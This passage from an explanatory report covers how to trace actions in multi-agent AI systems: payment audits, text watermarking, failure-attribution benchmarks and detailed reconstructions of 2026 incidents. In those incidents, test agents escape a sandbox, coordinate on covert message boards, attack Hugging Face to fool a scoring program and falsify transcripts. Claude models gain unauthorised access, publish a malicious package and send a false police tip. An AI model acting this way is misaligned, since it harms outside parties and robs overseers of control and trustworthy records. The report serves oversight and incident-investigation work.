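The paper doesn't test these two measures on a working system. Nian and colleagues first scanned six open-source agent projects for security faults and reported 617, of which they classed 269 as critical. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, it automatically dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms. The count of 617 is therefore weak evidence of how secure the projects are, and even weaker evidence of how well they keep records.

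Their test of a gateway that checks and records each tool call is more useful. The gateway blocked all 48 attacks they had prepared, wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls, and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Such a short delay is a poor reason not to have a second writer of records. However, the gateway recorded only the calling agent and its session, not the full chain behind the call. A third experiment tried to identify agents from their text after the logs were gone. All three experiments used the researchers' own tools, and nobody has yet carried out a complete audit with the framework.

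### Tracing 200 payments

The invoice company can measure Attribution Completeness itself in a few days:

1. List all payments from the last three months that left accounts the agents can use. Take the list from the bank's statements, because a sample from the agents' own log can never include an action the log missed.
2. Draw 200 payments at random.
3. Give each payment's bank reference to somebody who didn't build the workflow, and ask them to find the run that sent the money, the run that started it, and the person who made the request. They may use only what a real investigator would have.
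4. Confirm each answer against another record. The register should show that the run was active at that moment, and the employee's request should exist.
5. Sort the failures by cause.
6. Draw a second sample from the agents' log and look for each payment at the bank, which exposes entries for payments that never happened.

Suppose the investigator succeeds with 168 of the 200 payments, so Attribution Completeness is 84 percent. A different 200 payments would have given a slightly different result, and the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 78 to 88 percent. The company can reasonably conclude that it couldn't trace about 12 to 22 percent of its payments.

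The 32 failures tell it what to repair. They might look like this:

| Cause | Payments | Links recovered, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account, so no run identified | 12 | 0 |
| No entry at all | 9 | 0 |
| Link to the orchestrator lost in a restart | 6 | 1 |
| Record of the employee's request expired | 3 | 2 |
| Entry names a run that had already ended | 2 | 0 |

The average depth is (168 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 200 = 2.58 links out of 3. Replacing the shared account would bring completeness to 90 percent, so the company should do that first.

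The interval assumes that failures are independent. If one outage caused all six lost links, a sample from that week would overstate the failure rate and one from any other week would understate it, so the list should cover several months. A random sample may contain few large payments, so the company should also trace every payment above, say, 20,000 euros. Even if all 200 traces succeed, the true failure rate could still be around 1.5 percent.

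The company can test whether investigators guess by deleting entries whose contents it knows from a copy of the log, then asking for the same chains again. For some chains, the right answer will now be "can't tell". Zhao proposes a similar test, with known violations and deliberately damaged records, but hasn't run it.

Bank statements don't cover everything agents do. If a reader run changes the supplier file, the company has no outside list to sample from and may have only several incomplete logs. Theodoro uses a technique from wildlife counting to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Suppose the tool's log contains 180 changes, a comparison of the file before and after finds 150, and 135 appear in both. The comparison found 135 of the 180 logged changes, or 75 percent. If it found the same share of all changes, there were 150 / 0.75 = 200. The two records together contain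 195, so about five are in neither.

In Theodoro's live test, the estimate's 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97 percent. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of faults in the test, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 90 percent. Without the before-and-after comparison, the estimate relied on only the two monitoring logs, which had lost entries in the same outages, and the interval contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs.

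The method can also fail without any sign. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the comparison couldn't see. The interval then contained the true number less than 19 percent of the time, but it looked almost as precise as before. A complete list from a second writer is much better than an estimate, so the invoice company should use an estimate only where it can't get such a list.

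### Identifying an agent from its text

Sometimes the text is the only record left, as when an employee pastes a report by several agents into an email and the copy carries no trace identifiers. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose marking the text as the agents write it, a method they call Implicit Execution Tracing.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. Each agent has a secret key, which the software combines with the last few tokens to make some candidates slightly more likely. A single token isn't enough to identify the agent, but over a long passage the agent picks those candidates more often than chance would predict. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, calculates each agent's average score inside it, and looks for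 places where the highest-scoring agent changes. This divides the text into passages and assigns an author to each.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, working from unmarked text, assigned less than 33 percent correctly. The marks didn't significantly reduce the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, existing methods correctly identified the agent at fault at most 4 percent of the time. Using the marks raised this to between 21 and 24 percent, which is still too low to justify disciplining a team.

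The method needs agents that cooperate, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the marks. It also works only on generated text. A bank transfer is an account number and an amount, and the payer run can't change the digits, so there is nowhere to put a mark. The company could use the method on the checker agent's written reports, but the marks wouldn't distinguish between five checker runs that used the same key. The company would also need to control how the model chooses its tokens, which the developer of a rented model may not allow.

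### How many organisations can trace their agents

Few organisations believe they could pass the sampling test. In *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (February 2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 28 percent said they could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all their environments, and 21 percent kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the survey. Surapani and colleagues cite the 28 percent as the share that can trace actions to a human sponsor, but the survey's wording also covered tracing to a system, so the share that can trace them to a person is probably lower.

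The Aembit survey, also by the Alliance, found that 68 percent of respondents couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's (Knowles, 2026, *AI agents blur human access lines in enterprise systems*). Security Point Break gives the wording as "very clearly", so the 68 percent may include some whose organisations can usually tell the difference. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports 228 respondents, all IT and security professionals.

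Strata and Aembit both sell remedies for the problem their surveys found, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. The surveys could also understate the problem, because respondents described their own organisations' records, and a manager who has never tried to trace 200 actions may not know how many would fail.

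## Reconstructing an incident: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it. OpenAI didn't know its agents had attacked anyone, even though it had their transcripts. Both companies' records were needed to establish whose agents they were, and outside investigators took another five weeks to publish an account of which agents had done what.

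The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a weakness in a program, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but it let them install software from Artifactory, a package store on its network. Agents found ways to leave each other messages in Artifactory and to reach the internet through it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

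### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not identify the model they ran on. It might have been a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The disclosure did not mention the possibility that the agents had escaped from an AI company's own test.

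By then Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and was using AI agents to read it. It had started with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands for analysis from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and did the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

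On 28 July, Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which Willison (2026) called extremely detailed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The company recovered the actions from the attacker's logs on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). The number of actions overstates the damage, because most of them failed (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, also said the attacker sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

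The timeline also treats the attacker as a single agent, whereas OpenAI's records later pointed to about 700 agent runs. Hugging Face could reconstruct what happened to its systems in great detail, but it could not tell which agent run took which action.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its research systems, which staff traced to ExploitGym. Nothing yet connected this activity to Hugging Face. Then, on 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, which the report calls Organization 1. When the responders asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face then reported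 two more matches from its own investigation: the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1.

These matches aren't equally strong. The agents had found a number of Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could also have found them, and the login for the Organization 1 account had leaked too. The server name is stronger evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have little reason to leave traces of a machine inside OpenAI. All three matches within the same few days are very unlikely to be a coincidence. But they identify only the company, not which of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI was running that week were involved.

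### Signals before the attack

OpenAI already had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. The agents had been leaving notes for each other in Artifactory since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

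A week later, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in its report that the significance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

The responders quickly and correctly identified the evaluation, the server and the method, but nobody with the authority to stop the agents saw a reason to. Better records would therefore not have changed the decision on 27 June. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join the response to such an incident and who may decide to pause or end the activity. The invoice company needed the same kind of named owner before its first payment.

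Many research workloads also shared one Artifactory credential by design, which hid who had acted, just as the invoice company's shared service account did. The credential let agents build their first message board without breaking in, and some agents later found a flaw that let them use it to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the outage, but this didn't give each agent its own identity. The board that agents set up on 8 July didn't check who was posting, so any agent could use any name.

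### Who took part

Two staff members from METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and one researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. In that report, an "agent" is one run with its own transcript, so agents can be counted.

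The investigators used the message board to decide which runs to count. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address and found 1,196 runs. Of these, 1,074 used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and 122 used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same days, these agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, which appeared as 1.2 million entries in the raw data because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

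METR then had a model read the transcripts and identify about 700 agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly meant to help the attack, such as looking for leaked credentials. The figure of roughly 1,200 is more reliable because it comes from a plain text search, while the 700 depends on an AI model's judgement and on a definition of attacker broad enough to include agents that never connected to Hugging Face. Neither figure would include an agent that attacked without using the main board. METR also found agents exchanging files in other places, but thinks those places carried a small minority of the relevant traffic.

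### From a message to its author

For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 of these transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion itself. To see how much this set left out, they drew 100 random messages from the board, not counting pieces of files, and tried to find the run that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those fifteen.

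OpenAI searched again and identified who wrote three more messages. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25 percent. A sample of 15 is small, but both tests show that the hand-picked transcripts contained a minority of the activity. The missing transcripts also limited what METR could learn. After the second visit, METR still couldn't tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was and hadn't yet discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

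For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 transcripts from the text search, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR sampled another 100 messages and had AI agents search every transcript for the exact tool call that posted each one. The agents found the call for 93 messages, and for six more they found the likely author but not the call. Some of those six authors' transcripts ended before the message was posted, some had lost the relevant part in a crash, and in one case a script that the author had left running seems to have posted the message. The agents found no author for the remaining message.

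From this, METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95 percent of the board's messages that week, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90 percent of what those agents did on the board. The sample supports both conclusions, but loosely. With a known author for 99 of the 100 sampled messages, the 95 percent confidence interval for all messages is about 95 to nearly 100 percent, and for the 93 exact matches it is about 86 to 97 percent. METR also estimated the losses from the running time that crashes had erased, and got 3 to 4 percent.

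The method resembles the invoice company's test of 200 payments, but it can't reveal messages that never reached the board. OpenAI estimates that the main board holds at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory. METR considers the estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully.

### Rebuilding the clock

Investigators need the order of events to work out who influenced whom, but the transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the time of every action with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a web page with a current timestamp. They assumed that all steps between two such moments took equally long.

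Suppose an agent's transcript shows the time as 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160. METR's method would place step 120, a third of the way between them, at 14:10. If step 115 was a download that took twenty minutes, that estimate would be at least ten minutes too early.

To measure the error in these estimates, the investigators hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, half the predictions were within 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the method does worst where there are few. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. METR had read the times of ten of them directly from transcripts, and those were right to within seconds. Its estimates for the other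 ten were within a few minutes.

Errors of this size can change which agent appears to have done something first, though they don't affect the overall course of the attack, such as the jump in activity on the morning of 11 July. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool's output before the agent whose method spread across the board. METR suggests that the earlier agents may not have publicised their methods as well, but also that its timestamps may be wrong. One transcript appeared to show a falsified output from before the board existed, which METR now believes is an error. A time field in every action record, like the one in the invoice company's payment record, would have made most of this work unnecessary.

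### Names, successors and lost memories

Agents on the board signed with names they chose themselves. Many used their task number, so agents with the same task could have almost the same name. For example, 23619B, 23619E and 23619F were separate agents. At first METR wasn't sure that a name always referred to the same agent.

The investigators also misread one of the most important names, "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages. They took it for a stage of some joint project, but on their third visit they learned that it was part of two agents' names. PHASEONE10841 had started the board and named itself after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. It chose a similar name, noting in its reasoning that it wanted to distinguish itself from the first. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects,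 and the second agent took over the work under its own name. The first agent kept running for a while.

An investigator who treated the two agents as one would wrongly credit a single agent with both founding the board and directing hundreds of others. Treating them as unrelated would also be a mistake, because the second agent's plans built on the first one's notes. METR couldn't establish which of the second agent's early technical results were its own and which it had compiled from other agents' work.

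Crashes sometimes reset an agent's container to an earlier state. The agent's memory was reset too, but the messages it had posted in the meantime stayed on the board. One agent found messages under its own name and remarked in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Its transcript had no record of them either, so anyone relying on the transcript or the agent's own account would have wrongly concluded that it hadn't sent them.

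On the morning of 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published a key and sent a total of 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but nothing showed that the claim was genuine, and at least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Under one percent of all messages were signed. METR settled most questions of identity with the larger set of transcripts, which let it trace virtually any message to the run that had posted it. Most names turned out to belong to a single agent.

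### How responsibility spread

With messages, authors and times in place, METR could follow the attack from agent to agent:

| Time (UTC) | Agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board for credentials |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c | Found working credentials on the internet and posted them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c | Got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files |
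| 11 July, soon afterwards | CURRENT | Reproduced the method and posted it for everyone |
| 11 July, early morning | MARB051 | Raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, afternoon and evening | JAN183411, LILY and others | Assigned other agents to parts of the attack |

The reconstruction isn't perfect. For the morning of 10 July, METR describes two working credentials and OpenAI describes fourteen, although both reports clearly mean the same discovery. METR thinks, but isn't certain, that 38148c was carrying out an assignment from MARB051 when it made the discovery.

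Authority is the easiest of the four questions to answer here, since no person had authorised the intrusion. The instructions limited each agent to the intended weakness in its own target, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Execution has a different answer for each row and for hundreds of smaller actions. Identifying the agents that gave out assignments may not answer the other two questions.

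The second PHASEONE agent was the busiest coordinator METR studied. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it, sometimes through several intermediaries. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent. But most of its assignments were about ways to fool the scoring program, and METR doesn't count it among the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. An investigator who assumed that the busiest coordinator was responsible for the break-in would have blamed the wrong agent.

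Most agents also didn't need an order to join. METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program, 25 as following an assignment or an agreed division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several labels, and nobody checked them in detail, but direct orders seem to explain at most a quarter of the decisions to join.

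Agents took part partly because others did. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is close to the excuse that Thompson rejects when officials make it. It also helped the attack grow, because each agent that joined gave the next a reason to follow. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 percent took part, some perhaps only briefly. At least one agent refused after recognising another agent's activity as malicious.

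No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were in charge. Two agents were using a hacked computer when one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. The other vetoed the request as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

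This looks like the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané observed in students, but the evidence here is weaker. The students could leave the room and get help, whereas these agents had no user and no obvious channel for a report, though none of them looked for one. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cooperating through improvised channels, which may have taught them to turn to peers. A reporting tool in every run would make the next case easier to interpret, and an agent might use it to warn someone.

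### Falsified transcripts and unreliable analysts

Many agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check whether they had found the flag by the intended method. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, but the belief led the agents to develop ways of making a transcript show a false result for a command. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain these false results. The real number is probably higher, because the AI model that searched for them missed several cases that the investigators knew about.

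All the falsified results that METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. It found no agent that had managed to rewrite an earlier part of its transcript. It can't rule out subtler cases, because a perfect forgery would leave no trace, but it would expect to have seen some partly successful attempts. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator rights on the machines that hosted it by 19 July.

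The two reports disagree on how much this mattered. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR describes false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors receive logs other than these transcripts, in which case investigators should have those logs too.

A second weakness is that people read very little of the evidence. A single transcript could be millions of tokens long, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while and expect that others remain.

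The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, it answered that the first might have exaggerated, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

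These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. METR saw no sign that the model lied to protect those agents but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this conflict because it happened to use another developer's model for its own analysis. METR could at least have given a sample of the transcripts to an unrelated model and compared the answers. It needed AI because a small team couldn't have read the material in six days, or even in six months.

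### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' behaviour in training in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the models and their instructions, actions and reasoning. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well its staff had responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

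The obvious objection is that a company under investigation shouldn't decide what the investigators may ask. For example, people let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. That was probably the most important human decision in the affair, and it fell within the agreed dates, but the agreed questions concerned only the agents. METR's report therefore describes in detail what PHASEONE10841 did but leaves out that decision, which the public knows about because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

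METR answers part of this objection in its own report. OpenAI let METR describe the terms openly, invited it back twice when it found gaps in the data, and removed nothing important that METR doesn't disclose in the report. METR also admits it worried that a harsh experience would discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this worry influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

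The report's findings about which agents acted seem sound, because METR tested how complete its data was and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set after the test showed that most of the attack-related activity was missing. Although the report is candid about its limits, it is weak evidence about who at OpenAI should answer for the agents' actions. That question may now get a fuller hearing because California sued the company in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

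### When a single agent acts alone

Anthropic's incidents from the same year were easier to attribute to a particular agent. Anthropic identified four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Seven runs were involved, each working alone for between 10 and 34 hours, so finding a transcript was enough to establish which agent had acted.

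Finding the transcripts was harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought an agent might have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it noticed another set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it, because the error was in deciding which runs could have been online.

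The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. However, the first pass would have excluded any incident whose transcript contained no such signs.

Knowing which agent acted also didn't explain why it acted. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's July report largely accepted this. Anthropic later reran the model from points partway through the transcript, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says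 it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". One of Anthropic's new monitors would have made the same mistake, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake, much as METR's analysts took the attackers' side.

METR will also investigate these incidents, on better terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

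A much smaller case shows how long a single action can go unnoticed. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The action was one web form submission among an enormous number of ordinary actions, with no swarm to untangle or stolen credential to match with another company's records.

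## Finding the step that made a task fail

A complete trace shows the invoice company which run did what, but not which step made the task fail. Researchers call that step the decisive error and the search for it failure attribution. The search covers only causes among the agents' actions during the run, so it can never identify the finance director's approval limit as the cause. Most of the research concerns everyday failures, such as a wrong answer to a research question. Because people take a long time to read the logs, researchers test whether a language model can find the step.

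### Two definitions

The most common definition comes from Who&When, a collection of failed tasks that researchers published in May 2025. The investigator picks a step, replaces the agent's action there with a correct one, keeps everything before it unchanged, and lets the agents carry on. If the task now succeeds, the step was a decisive error. If several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write this as a formula, which in simplified form is:

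> t* = min { t : Z(trace rerun with step t corrected) = 1 }

Z is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The decisive step in this sense is the earliest fix.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for TraceElephant, their collection of 220 failures from April 2026. Their decisive step is the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails:

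> t* = min { t : Z(steps 1 to t, followed by c) = 0 for every continuation c }

In the invoice case, the two definitions lead to different agents:

| Step | Agent | What it did | Could a correction here have prevented the loss? | Could a later step still have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Handed out the jobs, with instructions from the product team | No, it made no mistake | Yes |
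| 2 | Reader | Copied the forged account number | Yes, by flagging the change | Yes |
| 3 | Checker | Passed the format and the name | Yes, by looking up the owner | Yes |
| 4 | Payer | Sent 48,000 euros | Yes, by stopping to ask | No |

The earliest fix is the reader's step. The point of no return is the payer's, because the money was safe until the transfer left.

Chen and colleagues add a rule about roles. If one agent invents a fact and a later verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through, they attribute the failure to the verifier, because the task was still recoverable when the verifier received it. Under this rule, the decisive step in the invoice case would be the checker's only if its job had included finding out who owned the account. It hadn't, so the decisive step still belongs to the payer run, which never read the invoice.

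The same trace can therefore give three answers about which step made the task fail, depending on the definition and on one line in the checker's instructions. An engineer who wants to keep forged numbers out of the workflow needs to know the earliest fix, while someone deciding where to require an approval needs to know the point of no return. The earliest fix also depends on what counts as a mistake. If the orchestrator had written the checker's instructions during the run and left out the ownership check, the earliest fix would be step 1.

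### Who&When

*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) notes that Who&When covers 127 multi-agent systems. The dataset contains 184 failed tasks, mostly questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. In 126 of them, software assembled the team of agents for the task. People designed the teams for the other 58, and those logs average about 52 entries instead of 9. Human experts read each log and recorded one responsible agent, one decisive step and a written reason. They settled doubtful cases by discussion.

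Chen and colleagues followed a similar procedure for TraceElephant and measured how much their three annotators agreed before discussion. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so even experienced developers with the full trace often chose different steps.

Who&When tested three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error in a log. In the first, the model reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one entry at a time and stops at the first one it considers the decisive error. In the third, a binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this with that half until one step is left. The highest scores were 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step.

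A log has only a few agents but often dozens of steps, so the agent at fault is easier to guess than the step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculated how often simple rules pick the right step without reading the log. Always naming the first step is right 16 percent of the time on the shorter logs, and always naming the last is right 12 percent of the time on the longer ones. Together these rules would score about 15 percent, although choosing the better rule for each group requires knowing the results in advance. By that standard, the early scores for identifying the step showed almost no ability to find the error.

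### Full traces and the results of 2026

Scores on Who&When have since risen considerably. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reported 72.3 percent for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 50.0 percent for identifying the step. On the longer logs, its step score was only 31.0 percent. Jin and colleagues reached 33.3 percent on those logs in October.

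Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 percent of the 184 cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the decisive step from logs like these. Similarly, if the log in the invoice case contained only the checker's output, "details valid", an investigator couldn't tell whether the checker had skipped the ownership check or had never been told to do it.

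TraceElephant records agents' inputs as well as their outputs, along with each system's design. With outputs alone, an investigating agent running on GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for the failure in 54 percent of cases and the step that caused it in 17 percent. With full traces, these figures rose to 66 and 30 percent. Letting the investigating agent rerun parts of the task raised the step score to 33.3 percent but hardly changed the agent score, at 66.7 percent. Later methods haven't clearly improved on this. Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, found the right step in 35.7 and 27.0 percent of cases on two of TraceElephant's three systems.

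A company can improve attribution more cheaply by recording what each agent received than by adopting a better attribution method. Recording this information nearly doubled the step score without any change to the model.

### Prompts, trained tracers and graphs

Counterfactual prompting has the model reason about causes instead of looking for whatever seems odd. In A2P, a 2025 method, the model infers the cause of a suspicious step, proposes a correction and predicts what would have followed. The gain in accuracy is doubtful. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested A2P with six models. On the shorter logs, A2P identified the faulty step 21.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 20.8 percent for simply reading the whole log. On the longer logs, the figures were 8.3 and 3.7 percent, but going through the log step by step was more accurate than A2P on both sets.

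Training a model to find the decisive step in a failure requires examples in which that step is already known. Experts label too slowly to supply thousands of them, so *AgenTracer* generated examples by replaying failed tasks with corrections and by inserting faults into tasks that had succeeded. A small model trained on these examples beat much larger commercial models on the Who&When benchmark by up to 18 percentage points.

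ReCast runs the trace through an open model and, rather than asking for the model's judgment, records its internal activations, the numbers it computes at each step. A small second network, trained on about 2,500 labelled runs, then ranks the steps by how much their activations resemble those of known decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues instead train a network, DuoTrace, as a filter. It learns what successful runs look like and picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed one. A language model then judges only those steps and their immediate neighbours. Across six methods, the filter raised the step score by an average of 7.7 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the length of the logs.

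Models also tend to blame a visible slip, such as a badly formatted reply, even when a later agent repaired it. Dependency graphs address this. DCFA, a method Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, first lists all such slips. It then draws an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if a model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses this graph to choose a suspect step. DCFA follows the arrows in both directions from that step and estimates, for each step it reaches, how much closer the final answer would come to the right one if that step were corrected.

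In one logged task, agents had to find a character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8 a web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 an assistant made up an answer from them. DCFA's first candidate was step 9, but its final answer was step 12 because correcting that step helped most, and this matched the experts' label.

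The following step scores on Who&When are percentages. Wang and colleagues measured A2P and DCFA, averaging each score over six models. Jin and colleagues measured ReCast, and Zhang and colleagues measured the rest.

| Method | Approach | Shorter logs | Longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2P | Counterfactual prompt | 21.0 | 8.3 |
| AgenTracer | Trained model | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| DCFA | Dependency graph | 44.8 | 20.7 |
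| CORRECT | Prompts with a store of past errors | 51.6 | 20.7 |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | The same, after a trained filter | 58.7 | 31.0 |
| ReCast | Trained on a model's internal activations | 45.4 | 33.3 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the teams used different models. ECHO, an older method, scored 42.1 percent on the shorter logs in Zhang and colleagues' test but averaged 32.3 percent in Wang and colleagues' version. The second half of DCFA, which generates hypothetical corrections, raises its overall step score from about 30 to 33 percent but increases the running time from 32 seconds to 300. The extra time is trivial for one wrong payment but significant for a company that wants to examine every failed task.

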